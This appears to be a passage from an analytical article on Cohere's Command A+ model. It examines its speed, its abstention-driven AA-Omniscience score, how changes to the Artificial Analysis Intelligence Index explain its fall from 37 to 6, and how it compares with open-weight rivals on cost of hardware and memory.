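In tests before the release, Command A+ produced 281 tokens per second on Cohere's own service, faster than Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 nano and xAI's Grok 4.3, but slower than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 304. By late October its speed had fallen to about 166 tokens per second, still almost twice the median for large open-weight models. The model hadn't changed, so the drop probably reflects more users or different hardware.

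### Why a model can rank first for not guessing and know little

AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions from 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents or search tool, and they can decline to answer. The headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declined questions count as neither, so a model that declined every question would score zero.

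The "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Command A+ answered 9% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 14%, the lowest of any model at the time. That left 91% of the questions that it didn't get right, and it guessed wrongly on 14% of those:

$$0.14 \times 91 \approx 13, \qquad 9 - 13 = -4$$

This matches the score that Artificial Analysis reported. In the next table, the same arithmetic gives the number of wrong and declined answers per 100 questions for two other models. The figures for Kimi K2.6 come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and those for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview from VentureBeat:

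| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong | Declined | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 9 | 14% | 13 | 78 | -4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 39% | 26 | 41 | +6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 88% | 40 | 6 | +13 |

Command A+ ranked first for not guessing because it declined to answer more than three-quarters of the questions. A model can do this without being able to answer any of them correctly. Gemini gave six times as many correct answers as Command A+, but it almost never declined, so it also gave three times as many wrong ones.

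The table only partly supports Artificial Analysis's description of Command A+ as a model that knows its limits. Command A+ was good at declining to answer but poor at telling which of its answers were right. When it did answer, it was wrong 13 times out of 22 (about 59%), while the other two models were wrong a little over 40% of the time. Users therefore have less reason to trust a factual answer that Command A+ gives from memory than one from Kimi.

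Whether a business should prefer the cautious model depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth one unit, a declined question nothing, and a wrong answer costs $h$ units. Per 100 questions, the two open-weight models are worth:

$$\text{Command A+: } 9 - 12.7h, \qquad \text{Kimi K2.6: } 33 - 26.1h$$

The two models have equal value when $h$ is about 1.8. If a mistake does less harm than that, Kimi is the better choice because it answers many more questions. If it does more, Command A+ is better, but both values are then below zero, so the business would do best to ask neither model. On questions like these, Command A+ is preferable mainly where the company can't stop people from asking. An insurer whose customers can type anything into a chat window, for example, might accept many refusals to avoid a few invented answers about their cover.

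The caution could be more useful when the facts come from a company's own documents. If an employee asks how much parental leave the staff handbook allows and the search fetches the wrong page, a reply that the answer wasn't found is much better than a made-up number. How many facts the model has memorised hardly matters here. Cohere sells its models for this kind of work, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test it, so it is unclear whether the model is equally cautious when answering from documents.

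Command A+ no longer has the lowest guessing rate. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, using a later version of the test.

### From 37 to 6

The current page from Artificial Analysis gives Command A+ a score of 6 and calls it one of the least intelligent models of its class. The median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters is 23. Someone who compared this page with Cohere's launch post might think that the model had got much worse. The test changed, and older models that also hadn't changed lost points as well:

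| Index version | Period | Command A+ | MiMo V2.5 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 37 | 54 | 54 | About 37 |
| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | – | 42 | 43 | – |
| 4.3 | September to October 2026 | 13 | 26 | – | – |
| 5.0 | From October 2026 | 6 | – | – | 5 |

The scores for versions 4.1 and 4.3 come from Artificial Analysis and its announcement of version 4.3, except for the 13, which comes from its Portuguese page on the model, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*, as it stood shortly before version 5.0. The last figure for Mistral's model comes from the Japanese page, *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析*.

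Artificial Analysis replaced or revised every test in the index between version 4.0 and version 5.0. It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, IFBench and GPQA Diamond, and eventually replaced the phone-support tasks with AutomationBench-AA, which covers office software. It kept harder versions of Terminal-Bench and CritPt and a refined version of HLE, and changed AA-Omniscience only slightly. The new tests require longer work. In AA-Briefcase, for example, an agent gets up to 500 steps for each task in a business project that spans several weeks and has thousands of files.

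The index scores in the *LLM Architecture Gallery* are also comparable only within the same version of the index, because a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as the models (Raschka, 2026).

The results that Opper lists, multiplied by the weights of version 5.0, show where the 6 points come from:

| Test | Weight | Result of Command A+ | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | Rating of 356; points start above 500 | 0 |
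| FrontierCode (changes to real software) | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| CritPt, hard questions | 10% | 3% | 0.3 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 2% | 0.1 |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 5% | 1% | 0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | about 9% | 0.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, not guessing | 5% | about 86% | 4.3 |

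The two AA-Omniscience results are from May, because Opper lists only the combined score for the newer version of that test. The total is still about 6.

More than two-thirds of the model's score comes from not guessing. A program that declined every factual question and failed everything else would score 5, so a customer can learn almost nothing from the 6 about what the model can do. The same applies to the 5 for Mistral's model. Version 5.0 separates the strongest models well, but most of its tests are too hard to separate the weaker ones.

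Some of the zeros also come from strict marking. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 70% of the time would pass about 1% of the tasks, and one that met each 92% of the time would pass about a third. Command A+ scored 1%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33%. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows how a model that gets most of a document right can score near zero.

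GDP.pdf also helps fill the gap in Cohere's own document scores, because it gives models both page images and extracted text. A company that needs every figure and exclusion in a long contract to be right should not rely on Command A+ without checking its output.

### The gap that remains

The change of tests explains why Command A+'s score fell, but not why the model is so far behind others on the same version. Age can't explain the gap either, because MiMo V2.5 Pro came out a month before Command A+ and scored 26 points on version 4.3, compared with 13 for Command A+.

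The clearest example is work in office software, which Cohere says it designed the model for. In AutomationBench-AA, a model completes tasks across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It gets credit for each objective it completes, but nothing for a task in which it breaks a rule. Command A+ scored 2%, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 62%. Because models can earn partial credit, strict marking explains less of this gap than it does in GDP.pdf. Command A+ could still have failed some tasks because it broke rules or because the way of calling tools was unfamiliar.

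The median of 23 needs careful reading because Artificial Analysis sorts open-weight models by total parameters, which puts Command A+, at 218 billion, in a class with models seven times its size. The class below, from 40 to 150 billion parameters, has a median of only 4. Command A+ counts as one of the weakest models in its class with a score of 6, even though Mistral Medium 3.5 counts as above average in the smaller class with a score of 5.

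Although the new tests were harder, the median also rose from 19 to 23 when version 5.0 replaced version 4.3, probably because the set of models changed. Raschka found on 2 November that only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5.0 score. If the firm tested newer models first, the median of 23 mainly reflects models released after Command A+.

The best open-weight models are far ahead of Command A+. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's model of that name 55 points on the last revision of version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, where Command A+ had 13. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks models by Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a separate scale meant for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on that index, with 337 points, and Anthropic's Claude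 Fable 5.2 was the leading closed model, with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323.

The model that was closest to Command A+ in May is deprecated from 31 October, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), which directs customers to Mistral Large 4. That model scores 26 on version 5.0.

### Efficiency, private deployment and origin

Cohere based its case for Command A+ on efficiency and control as well as the index. In its launch post, it argued that efficiency determines whether a company can use a model at scale, because every model takes memory, power and time to run. Frosst, quoted by TechIntelPro, warned that people have little ability to shape their AI systems when a few big companies control the technology. Fujitsu, whose customers include organisations that want to keep their AI under their own control, praised the model's design and its performance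 as an agent.

Customers can run Command A+ on their own machines, which sets it apart from closed models but not from other open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, for example, sends nothing to Moonshot when it runs on an air-gapped server. Kimi K2.6 also has a permissive licence, so Command A+'s Apache 2.0 licence is at most a small advantage.

The efficiency argument is stronger against the largest rivals. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro need at least four times as many H100s as Command A+, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needs eight times as many. A hospital with two H100s can't use any of them, however well they score. Artificial Analysis' current figures also support Cohere on speed. Command A+ takes 3.5 minutes per index task, compared with a median of 13.5 for its class, and writes about half as many tokens. But it also fails almost all the agentic tasks, and failed attempts that end early take less time,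 so these figures may overstate its efficiency.

A fairer test is to compare it with models that fit on the same two H100s. Each row of this table uses one version of the index:

| Rival | Maker's country | Index version | Rival | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | China | 4.0 | 46 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 4.0 | About 37 | 37 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 4.0 | Just below 37 | 37 |
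| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | China | 4.3 | 18 | 13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 5.0 | 5 | 6 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | China | 5.0 | 11 | 6 |

The score for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes from Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, and the score for MiniCPM5 comes from Artificial Analysis (2026). All three Chinese models in the table scored higher than Command A+, and each would use less than half of an H100's memory at 8 bits. Command A+ therefore uses a lot of memory for its score.

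Small models have also improved quickly. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) called that model "truly astonishing" in August because it came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, had already beaten Command A+ in spring and scores 38 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

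A government department or defence contractor may have rules against using Chinese models, although Cohere's launch post doesn't mention China. In May 2026, no open-weight model available to such a buyer scored clearly higher on the index than Command A+. Gemma 4 31B was the most serious alternative because it scored about as well with a seventh of the parameters. The index doesn't measure speed or language support, but Command A+ was fast and officially supported 48 languages, which could justify the extra memory for some buyers.

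By December those buyers had stronger choices. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 26 in October, when Command A+ scored 13. If NVIDIA's model is about as large as Nemotron 3 Super, it would also fit on two H100s. In November, Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 on version 5.0, and Artificial Analysis found it did unusually well for its number of active parameters.

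Model Vault, Cohere's managed service for running models on dedicated hardware, now offers leading open models from other companies alongside Cohere's own, according to Cohere's documentation. A customer can therefore buy private hosting from Cohere without using Command A+.
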